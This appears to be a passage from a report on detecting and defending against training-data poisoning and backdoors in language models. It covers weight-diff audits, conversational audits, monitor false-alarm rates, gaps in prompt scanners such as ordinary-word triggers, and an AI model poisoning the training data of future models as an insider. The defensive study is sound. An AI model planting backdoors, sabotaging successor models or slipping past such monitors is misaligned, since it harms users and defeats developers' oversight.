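In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared methods that turn the differences between two models into ranked lists of words. They planted five backdoors in a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, including one that made the model work a certain topic into its answers and one that made it give a negative view of a person. They trained one of the five in two ways, then made a harder-to-detect variant of each of the six resulting versions, for 12 cases in all. The best method, which compared the models' weights, ranked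 a word naming the planted behaviour in its top ten in 11 of the 12 cases.

That score measures how useful the lists are, since a real auditor wouldn't know which word to look for. Petrowitsch and colleagues also found backdoors that comparing weights could detect but comparing outputs and internal signals could not, and others that escaped comparisons of weights but showed up in outputs. No single method worked against both kinds. One method that looked for the trigger gave the same result for a harmless model trained on the same prompts with normal answers, so an auditor still has to test whether a suspected trigger does anything.

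Published false-alarm rates may not apply to other people's models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that a detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The detector's published false-alarm rate came from models that all shared one training recipe. With an adjustment for the size of the weight changes, the detector flagged no clean models and caught every backdoored model in that test.

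Any comparison with an earlier version may miss poison that was in the pretraining data, because both versions contain it. Such comparisons also can't identify who made a change. The study of the planted obsession found that topics that are politically sensitive in China stood out most in an ordinary Qwen2.5 model, and attributed this to censorship added by the developer.

#### Audits by conversation

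Draganov and colleagues questioned the finished models to try to detect the preferences they had planted. An automated auditor called Petri hardly distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" worked better. A judge thought something was off in every test of a model that showed a preference for Reagan regardless of the prompt, but also in 30% of tests of the clean model. Direct questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only if the prompt hinted at a certain subject.

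### Watching the model at work

A monitor has a great advantage over a release test because the attacker or victim supplies the trigger while the model is in use. The monitor doesn't have to recognise the trigger if it can recognise the harm, such as an instruction to send login details to a stranger. *SilentCall* proposes checking an agent's tool calls, which requires neither the model's weights nor its training data.

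Scanning the input is less promising. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested four ready-made prompt scanners on triggers for models that handle text and images. One scanner, which detects gibberish, caught 70% of prompts with lookalike characters, but all four almost entirely missed triggers made of ordinary words. Two of the scanners look for planted instructions, which these triggers don't contain.

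Monitors that use a model's internal signals can do better in controlled tests. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite *Watch the Weights*, which flags inputs that strongly activate whatever fine-tuning changed in the model. On some backdoors, it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests while flagging fewer than 1% of harmless ones. At a rate of 1%, a service with a million harmless requests a day would still get 10,000 false alarms.

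Output monitors work best on actions and copied text, so they mainly protect safeguards and confidentiality. They can't detect a false answer about a medicine without a reliable reference to check against. The knowledge-graph check also wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless passages in its test. Slant is harder still to detect, because a single favourable answer about a politician isn't an error.

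### What developers report

OpenAI describes its data filtering in general terms. Its system card *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a published account of how OpenAI trained and tested the model, mentions "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". OpenAI used the same words for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* is slightly more specific, listing quality filtering, removal of duplicates, safety filtering and steps to reduce personal information.

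All of these could help against poisoning. Deduplication removes repeated copies of a poisoned page and makes memorisation less likely, and personal details that never enter the training set can't leak from the weights. But outsiders can't tell from such descriptions what share of planted examples the filters would catch.

In February 2026 Anthropic said it expected backdoors from deliberate poisoning "to be especially difficult to catch", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Anthropic's sabotage report from that month also assesses a less familiar attacker, an AI model that poisons the training data of future models. Such a model would be an insider, so controlling outside sources would not stop it. Anthropic assessed the same possibility for Claude Mythos Preview in April.

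### How the four harms interact

A single poisoning attack can cause several harms, as when a backdoored agent runs a script that steals its user's files. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), the backdoors activated in over 94% of triggered requests in every set-up. The agents' scores on a general conversation benchmark fell by less than 1%, so that benchmark would not have revealed the leak.

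Poison meant to increase leakage can lower accuracy, because it often works by teaching the model mistakes. The drop is noticeable mainly when an attack has many targets. Tramèr and colleagues targeted 250 photographs at once and lowered accuracy by four points, a drop that a developer might investigate. But an attacker who wanted to know about just one photograph would need at most 16 mislabelled copies of it, almost certainly too few to have a visible effect on overall accuracy.

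A developer who notices a loss of accuracy may not trace it to poisoning. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, found that reinforcement learning could restore the ability lost during poisoning without weakening the backdoor. A developer who treated the poor scores as an ordinary training problem would have improved them and released a model that still contained the backdoor.

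Poisoning can also have side effects that expose an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Someone who plants insecure code may cause emergent misalignment, which is far more noticeable than a security hole. Campaigns such as Poison Fountain could similarly expose other attackers' poisoned data, because a developer who finds a model's code getting worse has a reason to search the data.

Defences against one harm can worsen another. Differential privacy makes it harder for a model to learn true facts that only a few documents contain. Training only on text from established publishers would exclude the Pravda network but keep the state news agencies whose articles it copies. Those agencies would then make up a larger share of the corpus, because it would contain less text from other sources.
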